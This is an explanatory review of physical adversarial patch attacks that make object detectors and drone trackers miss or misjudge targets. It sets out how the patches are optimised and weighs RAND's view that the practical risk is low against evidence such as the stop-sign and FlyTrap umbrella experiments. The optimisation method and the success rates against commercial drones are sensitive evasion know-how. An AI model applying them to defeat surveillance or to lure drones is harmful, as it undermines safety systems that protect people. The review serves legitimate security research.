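# Why adversarial attacks that hide objects from vision systems are hard to carry out in the real world

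## How object detectors work and what it takes to hide from one

An object detector is a program that draws a box around each object it finds in a camera image, such as a person, car or road sign, and gives the box a label and a confidence score. Driver-assistance systems, security cameras, unmanned shops and services that analyse aerial photographs use detectors. Nearly all modern detectors are neural networks, models with millions of numerical parameters that engineers tune on large collections of labelled images.

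For more than a decade, researchers have studied how such networks can be fooled by *adversarial examples*, which are inputs deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong output. An attack that makes a detector miss an object in plain view is called a *hiding attack*, or evasion. Hiding attacks often work almost every time on stored images, where the attacker can set every pixel directly. In the physical world, the attacker has to print something, put it somewhere and wait for a camera to film it, and researchers disagree about how much of the effect remains. Part of the difficulty comes from the way a detector turns an image into boxes.

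### From an image to a list of boxes

Much of the early work on hiding attacks used a detector called YOLOv2, which *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) describes in detail. The model divides an image into a 19 by 19 grid and predicts five candidate boxes for each of the 361 cells, which makes 1,805 candidates for every image, even one of an empty road. Each candidate consists of 85 numbers. Four give the position and size of the box. One, the *objectness* score, estimates the probability that the box contains an object of any kind. The other 80 are class scores, one for each kind of object the model can recognize, such as person, car or stop sign.

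Nearly all of these candidates are worthless, and two filters remove them. The first is a confidence threshold, which discards a candidate if its objectness multiplied by its best class score is too low. A candidate with an objectness of 0.8 and a "person" score of 0.9 scores 0.72 and stays. Whoever runs the detector chooses the threshold. YOLOv2's default is 0.25, but Eykholt and colleagues used 0.1 in their experiments, which makes hiding harder because a stop sign that scores 0.15 is discarded at the default threshold but still detected at theirs.

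The second filter removes duplicates. *Soft-NMS* (2017) explains that nothing in the network forces it to produce a single box per object, so a clearly visible pedestrian usually gets several. The standard remedy is *non-maximum suppression*. For each class, the program ranks the boxes by confidence, keeps the top one, deletes every box that overlaps it heavily, and repeats with the rest. It measures overlap as *intersection over union* (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together, and *What's in the Black Box?* (2022) gives 0.5 as the typical limit. The procedure relies on the best-placed box also having the highest score. When a badly placed box outranks a good one, suppression deletes the good one, and the detector can miss an object even without an attack.

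YOLOv2 is a one-stage detector, which predicts boxes and classes in one pass. A two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN first runs a network that proposes regions likely to contain something, then a second network that classifies the contents of each region. Some recent models don't need non-maximum suppression, the step that filters out duplicate boxes. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector with two output branches. One produces 8,400 candidates and still needs the filter. The other, now the default, is trained to give one box per object and outputs at most 300 boxes per image. According to Jocher and colleagues, most detectors built on convolutional networks (the usual architecture for images) still use the filter.

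### Why every overlapping candidate has to fall

An image classifier is simpler than a detector. It takes a picture of one object and returns one list of label probabilities, so an attacker only has to make some wrong label more probable than the right one. A detector has no single output like this to attack.

Suppose sixty candidates overlap a pedestrian, and the best three score 0.92, 0.90 and 0.88. If an attacker drives the first down to 0.05, non-maximum suppression keeps the second instead, and the detector still reports the pedestrian, in a box shifted by a few pixels. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (Wu, Lim and colleagues, 2019) puts the number of candidates that overlap an object in a typical detector at hundreds or thousands. For the object to vanish, all of them have to drop below the threshold in the same image.

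Eykholt and colleagues note that a classifier usually receives a picture cropped around the object, whereas a detector has to handle objects anywhere in the frame and at any size. As a car approaches a stop sign, the sign grows in the image and moves from one grid cell to the next, so different parts of the network's output become responsible for detecting it. A pattern that suppresses one cell's candidates must therefore also suppress those of neighbouring cells. They also note that detectors can use context, such as where signs usually stand in relation to other things, which a pattern on the sign doesn't change.

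Since the attacker has to beat the best surviving candidate, one natural strategy is to target whichever candidate scores highest. *You Cannot Easily Catch Me* (2021) points out that this target keeps changing while the attacker's program runs. The alternative is to target all the candidates that would count as a detection, but most of them fit the object poorly and can steer the search in unhelpful directions. Researchers have used both strategies.

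### How researchers compute a patch

The earliest adversarial examples altered a whole image too faintly for people to see. That requires control over the pixels that reach the model, which somebody standing in front of a security camera does not have. The physical alternative is an *adversarial patch*, a printed or projected pattern that is computed from a model and disrupts detection when a camera captures it. A patch covers only part of the scene but can use any colours, and it is usually easy for people to notice.

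*Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) describes the method that most later work follows. A program pastes a square patch of random colours onto the people in a large set of photographs and runs the detector on the results. It then calculates which small colour change to each pixel of the patch would lower the detector's scores, makes those changes, and repeats the process with the updated patch. The detector's parameters stay fixed.

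What the program tries to make small is a sum of three terms. In general form, for a patch $P$, it looks for

$$\min_P \; \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\Big[\max_i \, s_i\big(A(x,P,t)\big)\Big] \;+\; \delta\,\mathrm{NPS}(P) \;+\; \gamma\,\mathrm{TV}(P)$$

Here $x$ is a photograph, $t$ a random transformation, $A(x,P,t)$ the photograph with the transformed patch pasted in, and $s_i$ the objectness of candidate $i$. The weights $\delta$ and $\gamma$ set how much the second and third terms count. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021) used this objective against a car detector, and *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) uses the same one.

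The first term hides the object by lowering the highest objectness score in the image. If that score falls below the threshold, so does every other. Wu and colleagues replace the maximum with a sum over all candidates, counting only scores above a certain level, so that the patch is not trained to lower scores that are already far below the threshold.

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over many photographs and many random transformations, a method called *expectation over transformation*. A pattern tuned to one exact view tends to fail when the view changes. The program therefore applies new random distortions to the patch at every step, to find a pattern that works on average across them. Du and colleagues rotate the patch by up to 20 degrees and vary its size to imitate careless placement and printing. They also change brightness, contrast and noise to imitate the printer's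 colours and the light outdoors. The method came from research on classifiers, and *ShapeShifter* (2018) extended it to the Faster R-CNN detector. It covers only the kinds of variation included in the transformations. Eykholt and colleagues warn that purely synthetic transformations can miss subtleties of the physical world, and their own method combines them with photographs of the real object from various distances and angles.

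NPS, the *non-printability score*, keeps the colours within reach of a printer. For each pixel $p$ of the patch it takes the distance to the nearest colour in a set $C$ of printable ones, and adds these up:

$$\mathrm{NPS}(P)=\sum_{p\in P}\,\min_{c\in C}\lVert p-c\rVert$$

Whether the term is included depends on the medium. In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) showed their patches on a screen and left the term out.

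TV stands for *total variation*, the summed difference between each pixel $p$ and its two neighbours, $r(p)$ to the right and $b(p)$ below:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P)=\sum_{p\in P}\sqrt{\big(p-r(p)\big)^2+\big(p-b(p)\big)^2}$$

Total variation, a measure of how much neighbouring pixels differ, is small for smooth patterns and large for speckled ones. Printers and cameras reproduce fine speckle badly. Bagley and colleagues describe how distance makes this worse, because adjacent colours blend as the patch shrinks in the image, and any effect that depended on fine detail is lost.

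How well a patch hides people depends a good deal on which score it suppresses. Thys and colleagues compared three versions of their patch in digital tests at a fixed threshold. The detector still found 26% of the people when they minimised objectness, and 78% when they minimised the "person" class score. The second figure is only a little lower than the 87% it found with a patch of random noise. Lowering the class score also tended to make the detector label the person as something else. One patch trained partly on that score came to resemble a teddy bear, and the detector labelled it as one.

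Many newer detectors no longer compute a separate objectness score, so an attack can't hide an object by lowering that score. In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) attacked one of these detectors, YOLOv10, by minimising its confidence score for the class "person" in both of its output branches. Their objective also includes the usual terms, one for smoothness and one that rules out invalid colours.

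### White-box, black-box and transfer

The program works out how a change in one pixel alters a score by tracing the calculation backwards through the detector, which requires the detector's parameters. An attacker who has them works in a *white-box* setting. According to Du and colleagues, this attacker knows the architecture, the parameter values, the loss function and optimiser used in training, and in some cases the training data. They consider this realistic when the target comes from open-source code or when the attacker can obtain the system and reverse-engineer it. But they assume it mainly because it is the worst case for the defender and so shows the most damage an attack could do.

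In a *black-box* setting, the attacker has no access to the detector's internals. The attacker can send the system many slightly different images and learn from its outputs, but Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, note that this takes extensive access, costs a lot and easily raises alarms. Alternatively, the attacker can compute the patch on a *surrogate*, a stand-in model that they do possess, and hope that it works on the real one. A patch *transfers* if it was computed on one model and also works against a different one. Patches can transfer because detectors trained on similar images for the same task come to depend on similar features. To make transfer more likely, Wu and colleagues computed some of their patches against several detectors at once.

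The US standards institute NIST (2025) also divides evasion attacks into white-box, black-box and transfer attacks in its taxonomy. Bayer and colleagues use "grey box" for an intermediate case, in which the only thing the attacker knows about the target is which images the developers trained it on.

A *threat model* is a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Two studies with different threat models can report very different success rates for nearly the same patch.

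### What the scores measure

They can also differ because they count different things. *Precision* is the share of the detector's boxes that are right, and *recall* is the share of real objects that it finds. A box normally counts as right if it has the correct label and overlaps the true outline of the object with an IoU of at least 0.5. *Average precision* combines the two. One goes down the list of boxes from the most to the least confident, notes the precision each time another real object turns up, and weights each of these values by the gain in recall:

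$$\mathrm{AP}=\sum_i (R_i-R_{i-1})\,P_i$$

*Mean average precision* (mAP) is the mean of average precision over all classes, so the two are the same when there is only one class. *Attack success rate* is the share of trials in which the attack has its intended effect. A trial may be one object in one image or, in physical tests, one frame of video.

An invented example shows how much these can differ. Ten pedestrians stand in front of a camera, and the detector looks only for people. Without a patch, it draws ten correct boxes and no others. We then try three patches.

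| Case | Correct boxes | Wrong boxes | Precision | Recall | mAP | People with no box at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 10 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 0 |
| Patch A: clutter | 9 | 27 | 25% | 90% | 0.23 | 1 |
| Patch B: hiding | 2 | 0 | 100% | 20% | 0.20 | 8 |
| Patch C: half-boxes | 0 | 10 | 0% | 0% | 0.00 | 0 |

Patch A makes the detector draw 27 boxes around railings and shadows, three of them ranked above each correct box. Every time the count reaches another real person, only a quarter of the boxes so far are right, and mAP collapses to 0.23. Yet nine of the ten people still have a correct box. Patch B really does hide people, eight of them, and its mAP is almost the same. Anyone who saw only that column would take the two patches for equals. (The ranking matters here. Had the 27 false boxes all scored lower than the nine correct ones, mAP would have stayed at 0.90.)

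Patch C is a worse case because it makes recall misleading too. The detector draws one box per person, but each box covers only the upper 45% of the body. The IoU is 0.45, just below the threshold, so every box counts as wrong and every person as missed. By the usual definition, the attack success rate is 100%, even though the detector has placed a box on all ten people.

Cao and colleagues found both effects in images with published patches, where mAP dropped to nearly zero but no person went completely undetected. Of the nine earlier attack methods they list, eight were evaluated by mAP, and five of those by mAP alone. They propose a stricter measure, in which an attack on a person succeeds only if no predicted box touches that person at all, because they argue that a car would still brake for a box around half a pedestrian. That seems right for braking and for most alarms, but less obviously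 right for a system that judges distance by the height of the box. Their measure is generous in one respect. It counts a whole image as a success if even one person in it disappears, so patch A would pass if the ten pedestrians stood in a single picture.

Other papers separate the two kinds of error in different ways. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026), which deals with radar images, reports missed objects and false alarms side by side. Its strongest patch made the detector miss 41% of the objects and produced about one false alarm per image, two effects that mAP alone would not have distinguished. *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025) adds a disappearance rate for hiding attacks. *ARMOR* (2026), a study of defences for aerial detectors, tracks the average confidence on real objects,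 which changes when objects are hidden but not when the detector reports objects that aren't there.

No single figure is enough to judge how well an attack works. Recall and success rates depend on the chosen threshold, as Wu and colleagues point out, while average precision covers all thresholds. Wu and colleagues report both kinds of measure, and so does *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of defences. Comparing a patch with a control also helps. The random-noise patch that Thys and colleagues tried hid about 13% of the people merely by covering part of them, so that share of any patch's success doesn't come from its computed pattern.

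### From a computed pattern to a missed object

All of these scores describe a detector working on images. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (2026), a survey, argues that the thing to study is the whole chain of equipment and software around the detector. For a patch to hide something in the field, a series of steps has to succeed:

1. The attacker knows the target model, or has a surrogate close enough for the pattern to transfer.
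2. A printer, or whatever else produces the pattern, reproduces it closely enough to keep its effect.
3. The attacker gets the pattern into the view of the sensor, on or near the object, and it stays there.
4. The camera captures it at a size and angle for which the pattern still works.
5. The effect lasts from frame to frame while the object, the camera and the light change.
6. The missed detections change what the whole system does, even though it may also have a tracker, which links detections across frames and bridges short gaps, or other sensors such as radar.

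## The view that the practical risk is small

People who think the practical risk is small expect most attackers to fail at one of these six steps. The fullest statement of their case comes from the RAND Corporation, an American policy research non-profit. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, written for the Office of the Secretary of Defense, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) concluded that hiding attacks pose less risk to US military systems than the academic literature implies. They argued that the attacker has to know too much about the target and lacks a practical way to get the pattern to the sensor (an attack vector). They added that someone with something to hide often has cheaper and more effective methods that don't involve machine learning.

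### One asset and three kinds of sensor

Zhang and colleagues built their analysis around an imagined conflict in the near future. Blue, the US Department of Defense, is searching for a valuable asset that belongs to Red. Blue has airborne cameras, synthetic aperture radar (which builds an image from radar echoes and works at night) and intercepted communications. It collects far more data than its analysts can look at, so AI systems search all three feeds and another program combines their detections. People review only what the systems flag. Red knows that Blue relies on AI.

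This arrangement favours Red in one way, because if the AI misses the asset, no human is likely to look at that stretch of footage. Red could also try to overwhelm Blue's reviewers with decoys, but Zhang and colleagues left decoys for later work.

This view assumes that the attacker has to use physical means. To alter images inside the defender's network, the attacker would first have to break into it, and could then launch more destructive attacks. That leaves paint, stickers, reflectors and changes to the attacker's own radio transmissions.

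### Five steps that all have to succeed

Red first needs reconnaissance to learn something about Blue's model, and Zhang and colleagues place a realistic attacker somewhere between the white-box and black-box extremes. Red must then build a surrogate by collecting and labelling images like Blue's and guessing how Blue designed its model. RAND's own evidence for these two obstacles is thin, because a badly informed Red did nearly as much damage as a fully informed one in a small experiment on an image classifier. Zhang and colleagues still expect a good surrogate to be hard to build for a real military system, which is plausible, but they did not test this on one.

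The better evidence for this view is that an adversarial pattern may not work when filmed. In a desert trial, patches that had cut detection to nearly zero in digital tests stopped working once the drone filming them was above about 100 feet, even though the attacker had full knowledge of the detectors. Attackers also cannot choose the height or angle from which they are observed.

An attacker could compensate by using a larger patch, but larger patches are harder to place. Zhang and colleagues estimate that at military surveillance distances, the patches would need to be at least the size of football fields. An attacker might be able to place one that large beside a fixed installation, but it would not fit on a truck.

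Finally, Blue has other sensors. A printed pattern over the asset does not change a radar image or an intercepted radio call. Zhang and colleagues describe the attacks of the time as limited to one kind of sensor.

Some invented probabilities show how quickly a chain like this shrinks. Suppose that half of all attackers are well equipped and half are poorly equipped:

| Step | Average attacker | Well equipped | Poorly equipped |
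|---|---|---|---|
| Learns enough about the model | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Builds a surrogate that works | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Makes a pattern that survives filming | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Gets it into place | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Escapes the other sensors | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Product of the column | 0.009 | 0.086 | 0.0001 |

The first column gives less than one success in a hundred attempts, although no single step looks hopeless. But that figure is wrong. The true average is the mean of the other two products, 0.043, which is almost five times as high. Multiplying the averages treats the steps as independent, when in fact an attacker who is good at one tends to be good at the rest. The correct calculation takes the probability of each step *given that the earlier ones succeeded*:

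$$P(\text{hidden})=P(S_1)\,P(S_2\mid S_1)\cdots P(S_5\mid S_1,\dots,S_4)$$

where $S_1$ to $S_5$ are the five steps. For a defence ministry, the second column probably matters most anyway, since its likely opponents are other states.

Correlation can also lower the attacker's chances. The largest patches are the most likely to survive filming but the hardest to place. If Red could place only one in five of the patches that survive, the probability of completing both steps would be 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, instead of the 0.15 calculated from the first column. This trade-off is the best part of RAND's argument, because better intelligence about Blue's model does little to remove it.

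A defender's sensors can also fail together. Zhang and colleagues give an example that involved no attack. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had a camera, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. According to RAND's reading of the official investigation, two of these three systems failed to detect her correctly, so a majority vote would also have failed. In the last 5.6 seconds before the crash, the software changed its classification of her at least six times, and each time it discarded its record of her movements. A second sensor helps much less if the same unusual situation confuses both sensors, or if the software combines their outputs badly.

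The assumption of independence also weakens RAND's calculation for a patch on a moving vehicle. Suppose the patch hides the vehicle in 99% of video frames. At 30 frames per second, Blue's detector still finds the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds on average, which Zhang and colleagues consider enough for good software to track it. They state in a note that this assumes uncorrelated errors. On that assumption, the vehicle's chance of going unseen for ten seconds is $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. But consecutive frames look nearly identical, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next. If all 300 frames succeeded or failed together, the chance would be 99%. The chance in real footage must fall somewhere between 5% and 99%, but the calculation doesn't determine where.

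### Whether an easier attack would do

An attack that worked at every stage would still matter little if nobody had a reason to use it. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, proposed a test for this, which Zhang and colleagues draw on. The test is whether a motivated person with the attacker's goal would prefer a method that doesn't involve machine learning. If an easier method achieves the same goal, the adversarial attack is a poor measure of how secure the system is.

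The best-known example given for this view is the stop sign. In 2017 Evtimov and colleagues used stickers to make a model misread one. Someone who wants self-driving cars to crash at a junction could instead put a bag over the sign or knock it down. That takes no expertise, works in any light and from any angle, and doesn't depend on which model the car uses. Signs also fall over in the wind, so the designers of these cars have to deal with missing signs even if nobody attacks them.

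Gilmer and colleagues apply the same reasoning to other proposed attacks. If software misreads a number plate, the photograph may go to a human reviewer, so a driver avoiding fines would do better to obscure the plate from both people and machines. At a guarded checkpoint, a good prosthetic disguise would work better than patterned glasses because it fools the guard as well as the camera. They also consider an attacker who changes nothing and hopes the model makes one of its ordinary errors. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed with the weight they gave to such errors. He argued that for security it matters more whether an attacker can find an error easily, repeat it reliably and use it against many models. A good patch, unlike a chance error, would have those properties.

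Most of Gilmer and colleagues' paper criticises research on defences against changes too small to see, so it hardly applies to patches, which are usually conspicuous. Their test of whether an attacker has a simpler option, such as knocking over a stop sign, does apply to patches, but the answer depends on the attacker's exact goal. Knocking the sign over doesn't help someone who wants automated cars to miss a sign that police and other drivers still see. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a subtler attack may be easier to deny or may go unnoticed for longer, but they treat these as advantages rather than requirements, and they found no real case in which the change had to be undetectable.

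Zhang and colleagues directly compared an adversarial attack with cruder methods, using speech instead of images. A speaker-identification program was about 82% accurate on unaltered Mandarin recordings. A well-known adversarial attack reduced this to 70%, ordinary static to 56%, and a lower sampling rate to 32%. The comparison was uneven, however, because the adversarial attack came from research on fooling transcription software, a different kind of model. For radar, they argue without an experiment that an enemy who can transmit false signals into a radar image could deceive human analysts too, and would gain nothing by using a pattern that fools only the AI.

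### What RAND recommends

Zhang and colleagues still want the Pentagon to ask, for each AI system, whether an enemy would want to interfere with it, what that enemy could plausibly do, and what the interference would cost the enemy and a remedy would cost the Pentagon.

They also recommend withholding details of the models, especially the parameters and training data. Their own experiment again gives only weak support for this. They concede in a note that disclosure gave the attacker a minor advantage, to be weighed against the drawbacks of secrecy. Many owners already keep these details secret, which is why *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) calls white-box attacks unrealistic against most real-world systems. Secrecy does not rule out an attack developed on a surrogate model, though.

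Because the patch is sensitive to size, their technical advice is for Blue to enlarge and shrink each image before analysing it and to keep separate models for targets at different scales. One patch is very unlikely to fool all the models, and disagreement between them would be a reason to call in a human. They also advise Blue to combine different kinds of sensor, using software that keeps a continuous record of each object rather than only counting the sensors' votes.

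The remaining recommendations concern speed. Zhang and colleagues compare the problem to the Second World War, when each side kept finding ways to defeat the other's radar and radio equipment and the side that reacted faster gained an advantage. They want the Pentagon to follow the research, reproduce published attacks, and have support teams that watch for attacks and respond quickly. They failed to reproduce some published attacks themselves, and suspect that the inventors cherry-picked their results. They argue that an attack works only once, because Blue can retrain its model on a patch after discovering it. In RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks*, Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas made a similar point about the stripes on Russian trucks, but added that the painters could then change the pattern. Noticing an attack is harder for Blue than retraining, because a successful hiding attack produces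 no detection for anyone to review. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that discovering one may depend on spot checks and luck.

### How far the conclusion reaches

RAND finished this research in August 2021, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge its limits. They tried only a few combinations of model and attack, and all three detectors in the desert trial used the same architecture, Faster R-CNN. They studied only false negatives and left out digital delivery, in which an intruder alters sensor data on its way to the model, although they call it a large attack surface. They also expected the field to change and thought attacks on speech recognition might already be approaching practical use.

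The argument that the risk is small is much stronger for aerial reconnaissance than for close-range cameras, such as those in shops. Much of it depends on distance, and RAND's example of a realistic case puts the sensor 250 kilometres from its target. A shop camera sees a customer from a few metres away, where a printed shirt can fill a good part of the picture, and there may be no radar to check the result.

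### Who holds the view now

In commercial settings, the argument has become one about whether defences are worth their drawbacks. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that most real-world applications have no immediate need for *robust* models, which developers train to resist adversarial attacks. These models usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs, and training one can take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation as training a standard model. Two of the three researchers work in industry, at the security company CrowdStrike and the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton.

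They measure risk as the probability of an attack multiplied by its cost. Let $A$ be the accuracy of the normal model, $z$ the accuracy lost by making it robust, and $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs $c_n$ and a successful attack costs $c_a$. If every attack beats the normal model, while the robust model does as well on attacks as on anything else, the two models break even (before training costs) when

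$$c_a\,p\,(A-z)=c_n\,(1-p)\,z$$

If a successful attack and an ordinary error do equal harm, this reduces to $z=pA$. For a model that is 95% accurate and faces attacks on 1% of its inputs, robustness is then worth having only if it lowers accuracy by less than 0.95 percentage points. If a successful attack does a hundred times as much harm as an ordinary error, the full formula allows a loss of almost 48 points. Raff and colleagues accept that the harms can differ by orders of magnitude, as in loan fraud, and that some systems need robust models. Assuming equal harm seems fair for a car that misses a pedestrian, since the result is the same whatever caused the miss, but it seems wrong for a military search, where the object an enemy chooses to hide is likely to be the one that matters.

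Smith and Ingram (2025), of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, partly share this view. In *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, they say that academic work on adversarial AI is often removed from operational considerations and may fail in real situations. They cite the RAND report for this, so their agreement adds little independent evidence. They also think that an attacker with access to the computers will often find a conventional cyberattack more practical, which shifts the danger to the digital route that the RAND report did not cover.

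DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, starts from similar facts but does not conclude that the risk is small. Its *SABER* page, which describes a programme for testing military AI, states that adversarial attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings" and calls the resulting risks largely unknown. In DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), Nathaniel Bastian, the programme's manager, says that researchers haven't fully explored how an enemy could combine different attacks to cause real harm. The lack of demonstrated attacks could mean that they are impractical, or that few people have tried them outside the laboratory.

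## The view that the risk is real and growing

Other researchers are less reassured by the lack of demonstrated attacks. They think the failures of today's published methods are a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do with more effort. For example, in July 2017, four researchers at the University of Illinois suggested that a moving camera might make physical adversarial examples harmless. A reply appeared within days, and by December three of the four had built a stop sign that detectors often missed.

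### The stop signs of 2017

Earlier physical tests had photographed each printed pattern once, from close up, whereas a car's camera captures a sign from many distances. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) tested whether this difference matters in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*. They cropped the signs out of 100 photographs and used three standard methods to alter each one so that the YOLO detector would miss it. They then printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, which they considered equivalent to a few metres for a full-size sign.

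At 0.5 metres, the detector found 65% of the unaltered prints but only 29% of those altered by the most effective method. At 1.5 metres, where the camera could no longer resolve the alteration's fine detail, it found 28% of the unaltered prints and 27% of the altered ones.

Lu and colleagues also fixed larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it, with the detector processing two frames a second. In one run, the detector mistook an altered sign for a sports ball in two frames and identified it correctly in the rest. In the other runs, it recognized altered and unaltered signs about equally well. They argued that a car taking a majority vote over recent frames would still recognize the sign.

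Their conclusion was more careful than their title. They wrote that adversarial examples might prove "a curiosity with little practical impact" if nobody could build a pattern that worked under most viewing conditions. They also conceded that their attack was not ideal, because it tried to change every number the detector produced instead of focusing on the stop-sign score.

One of their own results suggested otherwise. They had altered another 30 signs to fool a sign classifier, and one method gave these signs a coarser texture. The detector found 47% of them at 0.5 metres and 7% at 1.5 metres, compared with 67% and 30% of the unaltered versions. The 7% is two of 30 signs, so the figure is uncertain, but it is some evidence that distance weakens fine patterns more than coarse ones.

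In Quartz's *Instead of hacking self-driving cars, researchers are trying to hack the world*, Ian Goodfellow objected that the patterns clearly interfered with the detector. Nicolas Papernot, another early researcher on adversarial examples, expected a more sophisticated attacker to compute a pattern for many angles at once, which OpenAI did within five days.

Athalye's reply, *Robust adversarial inputs* (2017), first confirmed that ordinary adversarial examples are fragile. Enlarging an altered picture of a cat by 0.2% restored the correct label. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye and Sutskever, 2017) then compared three ways of making a classifier label the cat an oil filter at any magnification from 1 to 5. A picture computed at one size worked only at that size, and one computed at five fixed magnifications worked at those five but failed in between. Expectation over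 transformation, which used random magnifications, produced a picture that worked across the whole range. Athalye and Sutskever also printed their images and filmed them with a phone, and the images still fooled the classifier.

This reply undermined the Illinois group's reasoning but did not test their claim, which was about detectors, because it fooled a classifier. In October, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) defended the claim in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. They ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on videos of the signs with which Evtimov and colleagues had fooled a classifier, and both detectors found them about as well as real signs. Evtimov and colleagues had cropped each sign out of the picture before classifying it. A detector has to locate the sign itself, and the box it draws is usually a little off-centre, so a pattern must also still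 work when it is shifted within the box. Lu and colleagues wrote that there was "currently no evidence" of patterns that could do this, though they did not claim that detectors were immune.

Two months later, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) supplied the evidence themselves in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*. They filmed stop signs from an approaching camera, marked the corners of the sign by hand in each selected frame, and computed one pattern that lowered Faster R-CNN's average stop-sign score over the training frames. They printed three such patterns at full size, stuck them to a real sign and drove past. The table gives the number of frames in which Faster R-CNN found the sign.

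| Pattern | Pasted into stored images | Printed and filmed | Ordinary sign nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy changes, version 1 | 1 of 110 | 121 of 185 (65%) | 109 of 187 (58%) |
| Heavy changes, version 2 | 10 of 110 | 86 of 201 (43%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| Extreme changes | 1 of 40 | 78 of 209 (37%) | 151 of 205 (74%) |

All three patterns worked almost perfectly on stored images, but only the most extreme one clearly worked in print. Its success also depended on the background. Faster R-CNN found the sign in 13 of 77 frames against trees and in 65 of 132 against the sky. In the closest frames against the sky, it found the altered sign 48 times out of 51 and the ordinary one 45 times out of 51, so the pattern had no visible effect at that range. YOLO, which was not used to compute the pattern, found the sign in 105 of the 209 frames. Patterns confined to a small area, like a sticker, mostly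 failed even on stored images.

The Illinois group's measurements from July are still valid, but the group wrongly suspected that a weakness of the existing methods was a lasting property of detectors. Researchers showed otherwise in less than half a year. The same caution applies to RAND's desert trial, but less to the physical limits RAND described, because computation cannot restore detail that a distant camera never recorded.

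The episode is weaker evidence of practical danger. In October the group had said that a pattern that fools a detector only occasionally, under the right circumstances, was more likely than one that always works, and they thought it would be much less of a nuisance. The December sign fits that description fairly well. Covering the sign with a bag, as Gilmer and colleagues proposed, would have hidden it better at every distance. A single episode in which the sceptics were wrong also can't show how often they are wrong, because people don't retell the cases in which a predicted attack never arrived.

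Attacks continued to improve. In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues used only stickers to make a detector ignore a real stop sign in scenes with varying distance and perspective. The patterns were still conspicuous, though. The *ShapeShifter* paper predicts that a person would probably notice its altered signs and would probably still read them correctly.

### An umbrella against three commercial drones

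The best recent evidence is *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025), which attacked consumer camera drones that automatically follow a person. The researchers work at the University of California, Irvine, and their paper appeared at NDSS, a leading security conference, in February 2026.

A drone that follows a person uses a single-object tracker. The user marks the person in one image, and in each later frame the tracker draws a box around whatever best matches the marked person. The drone flies to keep the box centred and at its original size. If the box shrinks, as it would if the person walked away, the drone moves closer. To exploit this, the person being followed opens an umbrella with a computed pattern on it and points it at the drone. The box shrinks onto a small part of the pattern, so the drone approaches.

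The geometry is simple. An object of length $s$ at distance $d$ has length $fs/d$ in the image, where $f$ is the camera's focal length. A person of height $s_h$ at the starting distance $d_0$ therefore gets a box of height $fs_h/d_0$. If the box later covers only a fraction $r$ of an umbrella of height $s_u$, the drone advances until the new box is as large as the old one:

$$\frac{f s_u r}{d}=\frac{f s_h}{d_0}\quad\Rightarrow\quad d=\frac{s_u}{s_h}\,r\,d_0$$

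If the umbrella is as tall as the person crouching behind it and the box shrinks to half its height, a drone that started 12 metres away stops at 6. The drone will come closer only if the box keeps shrinking as the camera approaches, so Xie and colleagues computed some of their patterns over a simulated series of ever closer views. In white-box tests on two open-source trackers, these patterns brought the drone to within half a metre, whichever of the seven starting distances was used. For safety, an experimenter carried the drone towards the umbrella instead of flying it.

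The patterns worked poorly on trackers they were not made for. Xie and colleagues scored them by averaging success over many thresholds for how small the box must become and how confident the tracker must be. On this scale, a pattern that reliably halves the box scores about 50%. The patterns computed over closer views averaged 53.6% on the trackers they were made for and 4.0% on others. Simpler patterns, computed without the closer views, averaged 13.1% on other trackers. The best of these, made for the transformer-based tracker MixFormer, scored 18.2% and looked rather like a standing person.

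Xie and colleagues then tried their umbrellas on three consumer drones without any knowledge of the software inside. They flew each drone ten times:

| Drone | Starting distance | Came within 9 m | Came within 6 m | Came within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | not applicable | not applicable | 6 of 10 |
| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | not applicable | not applicable | 8 of 10 |

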